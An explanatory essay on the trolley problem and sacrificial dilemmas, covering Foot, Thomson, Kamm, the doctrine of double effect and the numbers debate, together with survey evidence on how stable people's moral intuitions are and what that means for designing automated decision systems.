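# Moral dilemmas without stable intuitions: the trolley cases and what they imply for machine ethics

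## What separates a clear moral case from a gray-area one?

A moral case is clear when nearly everyone agrees about it and each person gives the same answer when asked again. It is a gray area when people disagree, or when someone's answer changes even though they have learned nothing new that bears on it. Torturing someone for fun is a clear case. Turning a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track where it will kill one is less clear. Some people think it is a duty, others think it is allowed but not required, and one of the philosophers who made the case famous later concluded that it is wrong. In more ordinary situations, a driver should clearly stop for a pedestrian crossing the road, but equally careful doctors will disagree about which of two closely matched patients should get the only donor kidney.

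The trolley cases are the best-known examples of a sacrificial dilemma, a case in which the only way to save some people is an act that kills someone else. The British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced them as a side question in a debate about abortion, in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). She imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men working on one and one man on the other. She compared him with a judge who can stop a riot, in which the mob holds five hostages, only by framing and executing an innocent man. In both cases one man dies in place of five, yet Foot thought that we say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, while most of us would be appalled if the judge had the innocent man executed. Much of the later literature is an attempt to explain why we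 judge the two cases differently.

### Four cases

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the trolley cases the form most people now know. In *The Trolley Problem* (1985), she made the decision-maker a passer-by instead of Foot's driver and added a case set on a bridge.

In Switch, a trolley's brakes have failed and its driver has fainted. It is running towards five workmen who cannot get off the track in time. A bystander can throw a switch that will send the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one workman instead. May the bystander throw the switch?

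In Footbridge, a runaway trolley is again heading for five workmen. The bystander, on a bridge over the track, knows that only a very heavy weight in the trolley's path will stop it. The only one within reach is a large man leaning over the railing. A small shove would send him onto the track, where the trolley would kill him and stop before reaching the five. May the bystander push him?

In Transplant, a surgeon whose transplants never fail has five patients who will die today without new organs. Two need a lung, two need a kidney and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks him for his organs, and he refuses. May the surgeon kill him anyway and use his organs to save the five?

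In all three cases, one person dies if the agent acts and five die if the agent does not. Thomson judged in 1985 that the bystander may throw the switch. Everyone she asked about the other two cases said that the agent may not act.

So a sacrificial dilemma need not be a gray-area case. By this count, Transplant is about as clear as anything in ethics, though the count was only an informal report of what people had told one philosopher. The two-track trolley case is clearer on whether the driver may turn the trolley than on whether he must. When Thomson asked whether the driver in Foot's version *may* turn it, everybody said yes. Some went further and said that he *must*, but others denied this and even felt some discomfort about turning it at all. She allowed that people might feel more of this discomfort if a bystander turned the trolley instead of the driver. Reports that people agree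 about Switch therefore need to specify which question they agreed on.

In a fourth case, two patients need the only available kidney. If we assume that whoever goes without it will die, either choice saves one life and loses one, so numbers cannot decide it. The case comes from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), which presents pairs of fictional patients. Patient A would gain ten years of life from the transplant, has one elderly dependent, has waited five years and is underweight. Patient B would gain twenty years, has no elderly dependents, has waited three years, is obese, and would be able to work twice as many hours as A afterwards. The answers split 53 to 47 in favor of giving A the kidney.

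Another pair from the same set drew almost complete agreement, and comparing the two pairs helps explain what makes a case gray. In the agreed pair, the favored patient would gain more years, is less overweight and, unlike the other, has a dependent and could work. The two have waited equally long, so every difference favors the same person. In the divided pair, B would gain more years but A has waited longer, so the answer depends on how much each consideration should count. In *Intuitionism in Ethics*, Bedke explains one dispute over Footbridge the same way. Two people may both accept that saving five counts in favor of pushing the man and that killing him counts against it, yet disagree about whether to push because they weigh the two considerations differently. W. D. Ross, a British philosopher of the early twentieth century, built this into his theory. He held that anyone who reflects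 can see that a promise or a harm bears on what one ought to do, but that we have no comparable insight into which consideration wins when two conflict, and can rely only on judgment.

Conflict between moral considerations cannot fully explain gray areas, however. Transplant involves a serious conflict, with five lives against one, yet nearly everyone gives the same answer. A gray area seems to require closely matched considerations on both sides, and nobody can measure how closely they match except by the answers people give.

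### What an intuition is, and what philosophers do with it

Philosophers call these verdicts intuitions. People also use the word for hunches, such as a parent's feeling that a child is innocent of a crime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) reserves it for mental states in which a proposition seems true in the way that "torturing a sentient being for fun is wrong" seems true when one considers it. A moral intuition is a judgment about whether an act is right or wrong that seems true to someone without their inferring it from other beliefs.

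Philosophers disagree about what kind of state an intuition is. David Lewis thought that intuitions are simply opinions. Others count only beliefs reached without conscious inference, or treat an intuition as an inclination to believe something, which a person can have without believing it. Still others think that "seeming true" is a distinct state, and the best argument for this view is that something can still seem true after a person has stopped believing it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines look unequal even to someone who has measured them and knows that they match. Similarly, someone convinced by the arguments for utilitarianism may find that the surgeon in Transplant still seems to do wrong.

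The dispute affects how to interpret surveys, because a person's answer may come from a theory they have adopted rather than from their intuitions. Bedke points out that two people can start with the same intuitions about cases and, after reflection and other influences, end up on opposite sides of moral theory. Disagreement in their survey answers therefore doesn't show that their intuitions differ.

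Philosophers use intuitions to test theories, and Transplant is the standard example. Act utilitarianism holds that an act is right if and only if it maximizes well-being. Operating would kill one person and save five, so the theory implies that the surgeon should operate. Intuitively, it would be wrong for him to operate, so either the theory or the intuition is false. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the surgeon also acts in secret. This rules out the utilitarian reply that people who heard of the killing would stay away from hospitals, so that the operation would do more harm than good.

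This is also why the cases are so strange. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, compares them to scientific experiments, set up so that one theory permits an act and its rival forbids it. She argues that spending less time on such choices and more on making sure real life always offers a third option, as some advise, would not help anyone decide between the theories. The artificiality also prevents disagreement about the facts, because the storyteller fixes them. Many moral disagreements are really factual. Two people may differ over boiling lobsters alive, for example, only because they differ over whether lobsters feel pain. Foot remarked that in real life the man on the track might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel and cling on as the tram went by, but in the story he is certain to die, so any remaining disagreement is moral.

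Ross called the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people "the data of ethics", just as sense perceptions are the data of natural science. The comparison allows for mistaken convictions, since perceptions can also be wrong and a good theory can correct them, as when a straight stick looks bent in water. But if an instrument gave a different reading of the same sample each morning, a scientist would want to know what was wrong with it before using it to choose between theories. Intuitions about gray-area cases raise the same worry because they can change even when the case does not.

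### Three things "gray area" can mean

People who call a case a gray area may mean that people disagree about it (disagreement), that one person's answer changes from one occasion to another (instability), or that there is no fact about whether the act is permissible (indeterminacy). Each can occur without the other two.

People often disagree about a case without either side wavering. Suppose two people have argued about Footbridge for forty years. One, an act utilitarian, has always said that the bystander should push, and the other has always said that he must not. Polling the two every month would show the same even split, with the same person on each side. Their disagreement gives no reason to think that there is no answer, because one of them may just be mistaken.

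A group's moral judgment can be unstable even when its members agree with each other. Suppose a hospital committee votes unanimously in March to give a kidney to the patient who has waited longer. In June, having forgotten the first vote, it reviews the same papers and unanimously chooses the younger patient. There may well be a right answer that the committee reached on one occasion and missed on the other. Similarly, people who judge by eye which of two similar lines is longer will contradict themselves, even though a ruler can settle the question.

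A less tidy example comes from the history of the trolley problem. In 1985 Thomson held that the bystander may turn the trolley. In 2008, as Kamm recounts, she reversed herself and said that he may not, any more than he may push the man off the bridge. Her answer to one and the same case had changed, and no fact about trolleys had come to light in between. She did have a new argument, though, part of which was that a person who wants to do a good deed and can pay for it himself may not make someone else pay. A change of mind that follows an argument is different from a change that follows a bad night's sleep, and a survey that records only "yes" the first time and "no" the second cannot tell them apart. (Kamm, for her part, set out to defend something like the earlier verdict.)

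Indeterminacy on its own is harder to picture because it doesn't depend on how people behave. Every car journey puts passers-by at some risk of death. For a trip to the shops, a risk of one in a billion is acceptable but one in two is not. Suppose that no exact figure marks the point at which the trip stops being permissible, but that a town's schools teach every child that the limit is one in a million. The townspeople all agree, never waver, and judge a trip slightly over the limit to be wrong. There would still be no fact that puts the line there rather than a little higher. Philosophers dispute whether morality contains such gaps.

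A tie differs from a gray-area case because it can have a definite answer. If two patients are alike in every respect that matters, that answer may be that the doctor is free to choose either, even by flipping a coin.

Researchers usually define clear and gray-area cases by agreement or preference, because these can be counted. Boerstler and colleagues call a choice uncontroversial when more than 90 percent of participants agree and controversial when fewer than 75 percent do, leaving choices in between unclassified. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) wrote 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, in which one action is clearly preferred, and 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, in which neither is. The first set includes the driver approaching a pedestrian, and the second includes a terminally ill mother who asks her child to help her die. These labels are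 useful for sorting questions, but they do not measure whether the people who agree would still agree next week, and counting responses cannot establish that a question has no answer.

Different kinds of gray area call for different remedies. If a group is divided, a vote can settle what it will do. If individuals waver, it makes sense to first ask them more than once. If there is no fact to find, neither voting nor repeated questioning will discover one, though either may be a decent way to choose.

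### Why automated systems make the question pressing

A bystander at a real switch would decide within seconds and almost certainly never face the choice again, so nobody would learn whether he would have chosen differently on another day. The designers of a program that ranks kidney patients, however, fix its rule before the patients arrive, and the program applies that rule to every pair that comes up, in every hospital that uses it. If the designers leave out instructions for close cases, the program will still follow a rule that nobody chose, such as picking whichever patient comes first in the list.

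Designers who do not want to impose their own answer often use preference elicitation, in which they repeatedly ask people to choose between options and build a model of what those people value. Boerstler and colleagues mention work of this kind on whom an autonomous vehicle should protect in a collision and on how to share scarce medical resources, and they note that the surveys almost always question each person in a single session. They describe a doctor who says one day that hospitals should share resources equally and the next day that resources should go wherever they treat the most patients, when nothing relevant has changed. It is unclear which policy this doctor prefers, if either. If another doctor would choose patient A on six days out of ten, a designer who asks once and writes the reply into a fixed rule will produce a program that does not match the doctor, because it will either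 always or never choose A, depending on the day of the interview.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, complicate this picture a little because nobody writes a separate rule for the dying mother's request. But training still shapes in advance how a model tends to respond to it, and a great many people may put the same question to the same model.

People who must decide a case can respond to an unstable intuition in four ways. They can use it, perhaps after averaging over many people or many days, on the ground that ethics has no better data. They can discard it and apply a principle, provided the principle doesn't rest on equally unstable intuitions. They can set the moral question aside and follow the law, which has long had rules about killing and rescue, though most were written for people acting in the moment. Or they can ask the public or its representatives to choose. This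 last option is more appealing when people hold firm but conflicting views than when each person wavers, because a poll of wavering people records how they felt that day.

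## Why has no principle settled the trolley cases?

A principle that settled the trolley cases would permit Switch, forbid Footbridge and Transplant, and explain the difference. If it explained these firm verdicts, it could then decide similar cases where our intuitions are less clear. Harvard University's *Case Study 2* (2007), a philosophy course handout, lists this among the reasons to care about the problem.

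Act utilitarianism doesn't separate the cases, because it permits all three acts. A flat ban on killing also fails, because the bystander in Switch kills a man. Most philosophers in this debate are looking for what they call a side constraint, a limit on harming people that takes priority over doing good rather than being one more consideration to weigh against it. It is hard to state this limit in a way that still permits turning the trolley. As Kamm describes the usual procedure, someone proposes a principle that fits the basic cases, someone else invents a case that it gets wrong, and the search starts again with one more case to explain. She warned her audience that no number of cases she gave them would be enough.

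### Harming people and failing to help them

Foot explained her cases by the kinds of duty that conflict in them. Negative duties are duties to refrain from acts such as killing or robbing. Positive duties are duties to help, such as looking after one's children, and she stretched the term to cover charity. She argued that negative duties are generally stricter. Most of us let people in distant countries starve. Foot thought there was surely something wrong with us for doing so, but nobody thinks it is the same as sending them poisoned food. Even a parent with starving children may not commit murder to feed them.

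The driver of the runaway tram has a negative duty to the five men and another to the one. He cannot keep both, so he should do the least injury he can. But the judge who frames an innocent man and the surgeon in Transplant would each break a negative duty to carry out a positive one. Foot's account also explains why we may refuse a tyrant who threatens to torture five people unless we torture one.

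Thomson challenged this explanation with a case in which a bystander, rather than the driver, makes the decision. The bystander in Switch can either do nothing and let five people die or throw the switch and kill one. The surgeon faces the same choice, so whatever forbids the surgeon to operate should also forbid the bystander to turn the trolley. But in 1985 Thomson thought that the bystander may turn it. She admitted that the line between the driver and the bystander is hard to draw. The driver may run over the five by "just sitting there, doing nothing", yet it seems right to say that he kills them.

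Foot's account also permits too much. Kamm imagines that the driver cannot steer, but can press a button that tips a large man off a bridge and into the trolley's path. The driver would then kill one person instead of five, as he does when he steers, so Foot's account permits pressing the button. Yet tipping the man seems as wrong as operating in Transplant.

Thomson had found a related problem. Suppose the surgeon in Transplant poisoned his five patients to inherit their money, and now repents. If he lets them die, he will have killed five people, but he still may not cut up a sixth to save them. A defender of Foot can answer that what counts is what the agent would be doing now, and the poisoning is in the past. This answer works for the surgeon but not for Kamm's driver, because both killings in the driver's case are still in the future.

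### Aiming at a death and foreseeing it

Catholic writers used the doctrine of double effect to argue about abortion before the trolley cases existed, and Foot once thought the arguments for it conclusive. The doctrine depends on a distinction between what people intend and what they merely foresee. We intend whatever we aim at, whether as an end or as a means. We can foresee other results of our actions with certainty without intending them. The doctrine says it is sometimes permissible to cause, as a side effect, a harm that it would be wrong to intend.

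The word "sometimes" matters because whether a deadly side effect is permissible depends partly on the aim. Foot mentions merchants who sold cooking oil they knew to be poisonous. Their customers' deaths were not part of their plan, but they were still murderers. Saving five lives might justify killing someone as a side effect, but making a living cannot.

One way to apply the doctrine is to imagine that the victim escapes. An essay in the New Statesman (2025) defends turning the train on the ground that whoever turns it does not intend the death of the person on the spur. That person might slip free of the ropes, and the rescue would still succeed. In Footbridge, if the large man scrambles clear of the track, the five die. The surgeon in Transplant needs the young man's organs. Foot's judge needs his scapegoat dead, so if the hanging fails, the judge must kill him another way.

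So far the doctrine gives the verdicts that most people want, but it is unclear what counts as intending a death. The bystander on the bridge needs the man's body to stop the trolley but does not need him to die, and so could claim not to intend his death. Foot ridicules this kind of reasoning with a story about cave explorers. A fat man is stuck in the mouth of the cave, the water is rising, and the party trapped behind him has a stick of dynamite. They could not credibly claim that they intended only to blow him to pieces and that his death was a side effect. Any serious version of the doctrine must therefore treat some results as so close to what a person aims at that they count as intended. Foot expected its defenders to have considerable difficulty saying how close a result must be.

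She also described a case in which nobody intends the death on any reading. A hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but making it will release lethal fumes into the room of another patient, whom the staff cannot move. His death would help no one, and the numbers are the same as in Switch, yet making the gas seems wrong. If the doctrine permits Switch because the death there is a side effect, its defenders need another reason to forbid making the gas.

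Thomson's Loop case causes the opposite difficulty. In Loop, the side track rejoins the main line, so a trolley sent along it would reach the five from the other side if the one man on the side track were not heavy enough to stop it. The bystander therefore needs the trolley to hit him, as the surgeon needs the young man's organs. Thomson nevertheless thought that the bystander may turn the trolley, since an extra bit of track could hardly make a major moral difference. If she was right, neither the doctrine nor the Kantian rule against treating people merely as means can explain why the surgeon must not operate.

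Loop is weaker evidence than Transplant. Thomson reported that some people felt more discomfort about Loop than about Switch, and a defender of the doctrine can say that they were right to. But the defender must then accept that a few yards of track behind a man affect whether one may turn the trolley toward him. It is also unclear how much support the doctrine has apart from the cases, since experiments have found that people's willingness to endorse it can depend on the order in which they judged the cases.

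Some philosophers object to judging acts by intentions at all. In one of Kamm's examples, a driver turns the trolley away from five people only because his enemy is on the other track. He intends a death, and he is a bad man, but turning the trolley still seems permissible.

### Thomson's answers of 1976 and 1985

Thomson gave her first answer in *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (1976), the article that gave the problem its name. She thought a president may deflect a nuclear missile heading for New York onto the smaller city of Worcester, but may not launch one of his own missiles at Worcester, even if that is the only way to stop the first. She suggested that it matters whether someone shifts a danger by doing something to the dangerous thing, as in turning a trolley, or by doing something to a person, as in pushing a man off a bridge. She added that people can have stronger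 or weaker claims to be spared a harm or to receive a benefit, so the right choice does not depend only on how many people are affected.

In 1985, Thomson remarked in a footnote that she seemed to have been "blundering around in the dark" in her 1976 paper. Her new proposal kept the idea of shifting a danger but justified it by appeal to rights. On this view, a right defeats an appeal to the greater good, so saving five people is not enough to justify killing one. The bystander in Switch has the further justification that the trolley will do harm whatever he does, and he arranges for it to do less. Thomson called this a "distributive exemption". It applies only if the agent makes the very thing that threatens the five threaten the one instead, and does so by means that do not themselves violate any serious right of the one.

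In Footbridge, the bystander makes the trolley threaten one man instead of five, but he does so by toppling the man off a bridge, which would violate the man's rights even if he landed unhurt. Nobody has a right that a trolley stay on the straight track, so turning it does not in itself violate anyone's rights. Loop passes both conditions. The hospital gas case fails because the fumes are a new threat, although Thomson would allow someone to deflect fumes into a room with one patient if they were already drifting towards five.

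The proposal handles a good many cases, but Thomson acknowledged its weak points. She was unsure why there should be such an exemption. Whether a right is "serious" is also a matter of degree. Others told her that the bystander may cross the one man's land without permission, or borrow his nail file, to work the switch, so trivial rights do not block the exemption. In another case, a mayor has invited convalescents to picnic on a disused track and guaranteed that no trolley will ever use it. Thomson thought it plain that the mayor himself may not then send a trolley down the track to save five, and she was greatly surprised that some people thought he may. She concluded that they took the right to be less stringent than she did. That may well be so, but a principle that depends on how stringent a right is cannot settle a dispute about how stringent it is.

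Kamm describes a harder case. Five people are sitting on a large turntable, or lazy Susan, in the path of a trolley that nobody can redirect. A bystander can swing them out of the way, but the turntable will hit and kill a man standing beside it. This seems about as acceptable as throwing the switch, yet Thomson's exemption does not cover it because the trolley never threatens the man who dies.

### May you impose a cost that you would not pay?

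Even in 1985, Thomson thought the bystander wrongs the one workman, though permissibly, because he sacrifices a life the workman never offered to give up. In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), she explained why she had changed her mind.

Thomson's argument adds an option to Switch. The bystander can turn the trolley to the right, where it will kill one workman, or to the left, where it will kill the bystander himself, or he can leave it to kill the five. Thomson held that he may not turn it to the right because, other things being equal, someone who wants to do a good deed must bear the sacrifice himself if he can. But nobody has to give up his own life for five strangers, so he need not turn it to the left either and may let the five die.

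Ordinary Switch has no left-hand track, so the bystander cannot sacrifice himself. Thomson thought that if he would not sacrifice himself even if he could, he cannot decently sacrifice the workman instead. Simkulet (2023), in *Trolley Cases and Autonomy Violation*, asks how the bystander could force on the workman a sacrifice that he was unwilling to make himself. Thomson also argued that even a bystander who would gladly have died would not be justified in sacrificing the workman, who may not be as willing and is under no obligation to be.

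If Thomson was right, there is no difference left to explain between Switch and Footbridge. A textbook summary from Oxford University Press concludes that the trolley problem is a "nonproblem". Foot's account would also become more plausible, because Switch was the main case against it. Thomson still held that the driver must turn the trolley, since he would otherwise kill five people himself.

The best reply is that we may often impose sacrifices on others that we would not volunteer to make ourselves. In one of Kamm's examples, a government may draft soldiers even if nobody, including those who set up the draft, would volunteer or is obliged to. Her strongest example is about drowning. Suppose I need my life preserver to stay afloat, and five people will drown unless I give it to them. I may keep it. But if I have a spare one, I may throw it to the five and let a sixth person drown, although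 I would not have drowned for them and he does not want to either. If it were wrong to impose a sacrifice that one would not make oneself, throwing the spare to the five would be wrong too.

Thomson could answer that letting a man drown is different from killing him. Kamm agrees, but then the difference between killing and letting die provides the explanation, and the principle about costs adds nothing. She thinks fairness requires less of the bystander. If he may turn the trolley on the workman, he must accept that someone else may turn it on him. She even thinks the workman may send it back if he can.

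Thomson argued that the driver has a duty to turn the trolley because one must not kill five if one can kill one instead. Kamm also objects that this principle would allow the driver to press a button that tips a man off the bridge, so it doesn't explain the moral difference between these ways of killing.

This reply defeats an argument against turning the trolley, but it does not show that the bystander may turn it. Kamm herself thinks there is a better argument for Thomson's conclusion than Thomson's own. Suppose a trolley is heading for eight people, and a bystander can divert it either towards one man or onto a path that the bystander alone was about to use to rescue five others from a separate danger. It seems he should block the path, and so let five die rather than kill one. We then need to explain why he may kill one rather than let five die in Switch. Kamm's tentative answer is that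 the five in Switch would have a complaint about being hit by a trolley, whereas people who lose help that a stranger was free to withhold have none.

### Kamm's principle of permissible harm

Kamm's own explanation depends on how the harm relates to the rescue. In Switch, she points out, moving the trolley away from the five does not cause their safety the way a medicine causes recovery. When nothing else threatens them, the trolley's moving away and their being safe from it are the same thing. That movement also kills the one man. In the hospital, making the gas kills someone, but it is only a cause of the patients' recovery, not the recovery itself. In Footbridge, the trolley's hitting the man causes the rescue.

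Kamm's principle of permissible harm says, roughly, that we may cause a lesser harm if it results from the greater good itself, from part of that good, or from something that amounts to bringing the good about. We may not cause the harm if it comes directly from a mere means to the good, or if it is itself such a means. The principle permits turning the turntable, because the five people's movement to safety itself kills the bystander. Kamm includes the word "directly" because she thinks doctors may save five patients with a gas that is harmless in itself but disturbs the air, so that germs from elsewhere in the building reach someone and kill him.

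Loop seems at first to break the rule, since hitting the man is necessary to save the five. Kamm answers that turning the trolley frees the five from every danger they faced before the bystander acted. The turn creates a new danger, that the trolley will come round again, and the collision only prevents this from undoing a rescue that has already begun. In another case, a deadly tractor is also approaching the five, and the redirected trolley will hit a man whose body stops the tractor. The five faced the tractor all along, so the collision has to produce part of their rescue instead of preserving it, and the principle therefore forbids turning the trolley.

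Kamm suggests a reason why these relations might matter. She thinks that in the permissible cases one person takes another's place in facing a danger. In the impermissible ones, we subordinate one person to the others, either by using him or by treating harm to him as less important than a tool that is useful to them. Her account depends heavily on this idea, but she leaves its deeper development for elsewhere. The usual complaint about her account is that it fits the cases too closely. Hardly anyone has a firm opinion about the tractor before hearing the theory, and if the principle merely describes one careful philosopher's verdicts in general terms, its agreement with them is no evidence that it is true. Kamm partly agrees, accepting that a principle that matches the verdicts must still turn out to reflect something of moral importance.

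Kamm's principle does not match all the intuitions, either. In a variant of the tractor case, the trolley presses a switch as it turns away, which stops the tractor, and the man on the side track dies without playing any part in the rescue. Turning the trolley now seems permissible to Kamm, but the principle as she states it forbids this too, because the tractor is still coming when the trolley moves away, so the five are not yet safe. She blames the mistake on having generalized from too few cases.

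### What happens when there are more options?

In these arguments, the verdict on a case is fixed and philosophers look for a principle to fit it. Peter Unger, in *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), reported that the verdict can change when the agent gets more options. In one of his cases, the agent can let a trolley kill six people, turn it onto three others, or stop it in other ways, one of which is to send a heavy man on remote-controlled roller skates into its path. Sending the man is similar to pushing him in Footbridge, and people tend to reject it when the only alternative is to do nothing. They tend to accept it when there are also options that kill three or two people, apparently because it then looks like the least harmful way of doing something they have already decided to do. Unger used such results in a broader argument for distrusting intuitions.

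If people do respond like this, their response is hard to explain with any of the principles so far, because adding options does not change what happens to the man on skates. Kamm considers a similar choice, in which a driver can kill five people, turn the trolley so that two others fall from a bridge, or stop it by tipping one man off the bridge. In her view, he may kill the two but perhaps not the one, because what matters is how the deaths come about. Anyone who finds it natural to go from five to two to one will think she ranks the last two options in the wrong order.

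Unger also described a three-way case much like Thomson's, but drew the opposite conclusion. As Kamm explains, Unger argued that a bystander may turn a trolley from six people onto three, but that a bystander willing to do this should turn it onto one person instead, even if that person is himself. Thomson and Unger agree that we should not impose a sacrifice on others that we would not make ourselves. Thomson infers that we should not turn the trolley, while Unger infers that we should be willing to make the sacrifice.

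### Do the numbers count?

Everyone so far has assumed that five deaths are worse than one. Foot thought this obvious when nobody has to kill. If one patient needs the whole of a scarce drug and five others could each survive on a fifth of it, she thought we should save the five. Elizabeth Anscombe replied in the same issue of the journal that if the doctor gives the whole dose to the one, none of the five can complain. None of them owned the drug, and the doctor did not waste it, since he gave it to someone who needed it. Anscombe allowed that "because they are more" is a perfectly good reason for saving the five, but she denied that a doctor who does not act on it does wrong.

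John Taurek went further in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), arguing that when we can save either one stranger or five, the numbers in themselves give us no reason to prefer the five. Each of the six stands to lose only their own life, so no one would suffer the combined loss of five. He thought that adding the losses together treats people like objects whose value we can total. He would toss a coin to give everyone an even chance. Taurek was writing about whom to save, but Thomson thought he might also toss a coin in the trolley case.

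The standard reply, which T. M. Scanlon and others have defended, tries to show that numbers matter without adding up losses. If there is one stranger on each of two rocks and we have time to reach only one, their claims balance, so tossing a coin is fair. If a second person joins one of the strangers and we still toss a coin, we decide just as we would have without her, as though her life made no difference. Each person deserves to make a difference, and the only way for her to do so is to break the tie. A follower of Taurek can answer that she does make a difference, since the coin now gives her a chance of rescue too. He can add that counting her claim together with her neighbor's against that of the person on the other rock presupposes what Taurek denies. Most people will still find it hard to believe that a rescuer should toss a coin between saving one life and saving a thousand.

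When the numbers are equal, it matters more whether the agent would kill or let die. Kamm thinks a driver at a fork who must hit either Jim or Joe may toss a coin. If the trolley is already heading for Joe, though, she thinks a bystander should not toss a coin to decide whether to turn it on Jim, and she is inclined to say the same of a driver. But a doctor with one kidney and two patients who need it kills nobody and aims at nobody's death, whichever he chooses, so the trolley literature offers no basis for choosing between them.

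### Which verdicts to give up

The table shows what the main principles imply about someone who would otherwise let five people die. "Yes" means that he may act.

| Principle | Switch | Footbridge | Transplant | Hospital gas | Loop | Turntable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stricter duty not to harm (Foot) | No | No | No | No | No | No |
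| Double effect | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shifting a threat without violating serious rights (Thomson, 1985) | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Permissible harm (Kamm) | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Kamm's principle fits these six cases as she and many others judge them, but she designed it with such cases in view and later found one that it gets wrong. Each of the simpler principles requires us to give up some verdict. Utilitarians must give up the usual verdict on Transplant, which is hard to accept. Defenders of double effect must give up the usual verdict on Loop, which is easier, and must also either accept the hospital gas or find another reason against it.

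The more sure we are of a judgment about a case, the more it counts against a principle that contradicts it. Kamm reports that Thomson would have rejected her own reasoning about the bystander if it had implied that the driver may not turn the trolley. Someone who is as sure that the bystander may turn it as Thomson was about the driver can follow her argument and conclude that its premise about costs is false.

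## How stable are people's answers?

A verdict about a case counts against a principle only if the verdict is stable. Philosophers who write about the trolley cases usually report each verdict once, so readers can't tell whether the philosopher would have given the same verdict a month earlier, or after thinking about another case first. Psychologists have tested the stability of verdicts among both the public and philosophers by changing the order of the cases, rewording the options, and asking again a week later.

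### How much people disagree with each other

*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) reports a survey of 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person rated the agent's act in trolley cases from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral. Switch averaged 3.7, and Footbridge, in which the victim was a hiker with a heavy backpack, averaged 5.3. Drop, in which the agent never touches the victim but pulls a lever that opens a trapdoor under him, averaged 4.5.

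These averages show that academics as a group see Switch as close to neutral and Footbridge as clearly worse. We can't infer from them how many people would permit turning the trolley, because a person may think it is bad but allowed. The doctrine of double effect might explain why academics rate the two cases differently, but philosophers were divided on it, with about three in five endorsing it.

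Knobe (2021), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, reviewed two decades of experiments and found that such disagreements mostly do not follow culture, sex or age. Early work suggested that men and women differ on the trolley problem, for example, but later studies found no such difference. In another old puzzle, a shipwrecked sailor saves himself by pushing a second sailor off the only floating plank. People's ratings of how much he is to blame cover the whole scale, and men's ratings are spread much like women's. When researchers asked people in many countries whether anyone could have free will in a fully deterministic universe, opinion split roughly in half in every region of the world.

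Temperament makes more difference. People who do well on short arithmetic puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong are more likely than others to accept killing one person to save five. People with more empathic concern feel more inclined to reject it. Temperament can help explain why people disagree with each other, but not why the same person gives inconsistent answers.

### The order of the cases

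Schwitzgebel and Cushman showed each participant Switch and one of the other two cases, in random order. The ratings differed depending on whether a case came first or second, even though its text was the same.

| Case | Average badness when seen first | Average badness when seen second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Footbridge | 5.5 | 5.2 |

On average, people rated Switch better than neutral if they saw it first and slightly worse than neutral if they saw it second. Ratings of the other two cases shifted less, and in the opposite direction.

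Order also affected whether people saw any moral difference between the cases, and without one there is no trolley problem to solve. Twenty-four percent of people rated Switch and Footbridge the same when Switch came first, compared with 45 percent when Footbridge came first. For Switch and Drop, the figures were 46 percent with Switch first and 70 percent with Drop first.

In an earlier experiment, published in 2012, the same two researchers found that the order of the cases affects philosophers' answers as much as other academics'. They designed the new experiment to give philosophers every chance to do better. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and to think about how they might respond to variants of the case or to other ways of describing it, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent a median of 98 seconds on the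 first case, compared with 49 for the others, and were less likely to rate the two cases alike. But the order of the cases affected their ratings as much as it affected the other participants' ratings.

Expertise did not make answers more stable either. Among philosophy professors who specialize in ethics, 26 percent rated the two cases alike when Switch came first and 56 percent when it came second, counting Footbridge and Drop together. Among other philosophers, the shift was smaller, from 42 to 52 percent. The comparison included only 99 specialists, so their larger shift could be due to chance, but these figures give little support to the claim that specialists shift less. The comparison between philosophers and other academics is more reliable because the groups were large enough to reveal even a fairly small difference, and no clear one appeared.

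The result surprised Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who wrote that they would not expect Judith Thomson to rate the two cases alike in one order and differently in the other. Their expectation seems right. The survey measured how philosophers in general respond, but the trolley literature depends heavily on a few people who have spent years on these cases.

### Why Switch moves more than Footbridge

People who see Footbridge before Switch condemn the push, then notice that Switch also trades one life for five and judge it more harshly. A wish to be consistent would explain this, but it should also make people who see Switch first, and approve of turning the trolley, more accepting of pushing the man. Mostly it doesn't, and they still insist that pushing is wrong.

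The same lopsided pattern appears with Transplant. Reading about the surgeon first makes people less willing to turn the trolley, but reading about the trolley first does not change their judgment of the surgeon. To fit such findings, Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (*Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, 2012) proposed the general rule that order affects only judgments about acts that people normally find acceptable.

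Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014) proposed that the order of the cases matters because it changes what people pay attention to. Turning the trolley in Switch starts two separate chains of events, one that saves the five and one that kills the man on the side track. A reader can follow the first and give little thought to the second. In Footbridge there is only one chain, in which the man's death is a step in the rescue, so anyone who thinks about the rescue has to think about the death. Someone who comes to Switch straight from Footbridge sees that the man on the side track is in the same position as the man on the bridge, and gives his death more weight. Seeing Switch first doesn't change how people judge Footbridge in this way, because they would notice the death there anyway.

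This explanation makes a prediction that simpler ones do not. Suppose the agent can push three people out of the trolley's path, but doing so will kill someone else. Most people find this fairly acceptable, as they do turning the trolley, even though the saving and the killing are not on separate causal chains. If Wiegmann and Waldmann are right, reading Footbridge first should not change this judgment, and their experiment found no change. As Knobe points out, a sample of that size could have missed a small effect, but whatever changes people's judgments of Switch does not seem to affect their judgments of this similar case.

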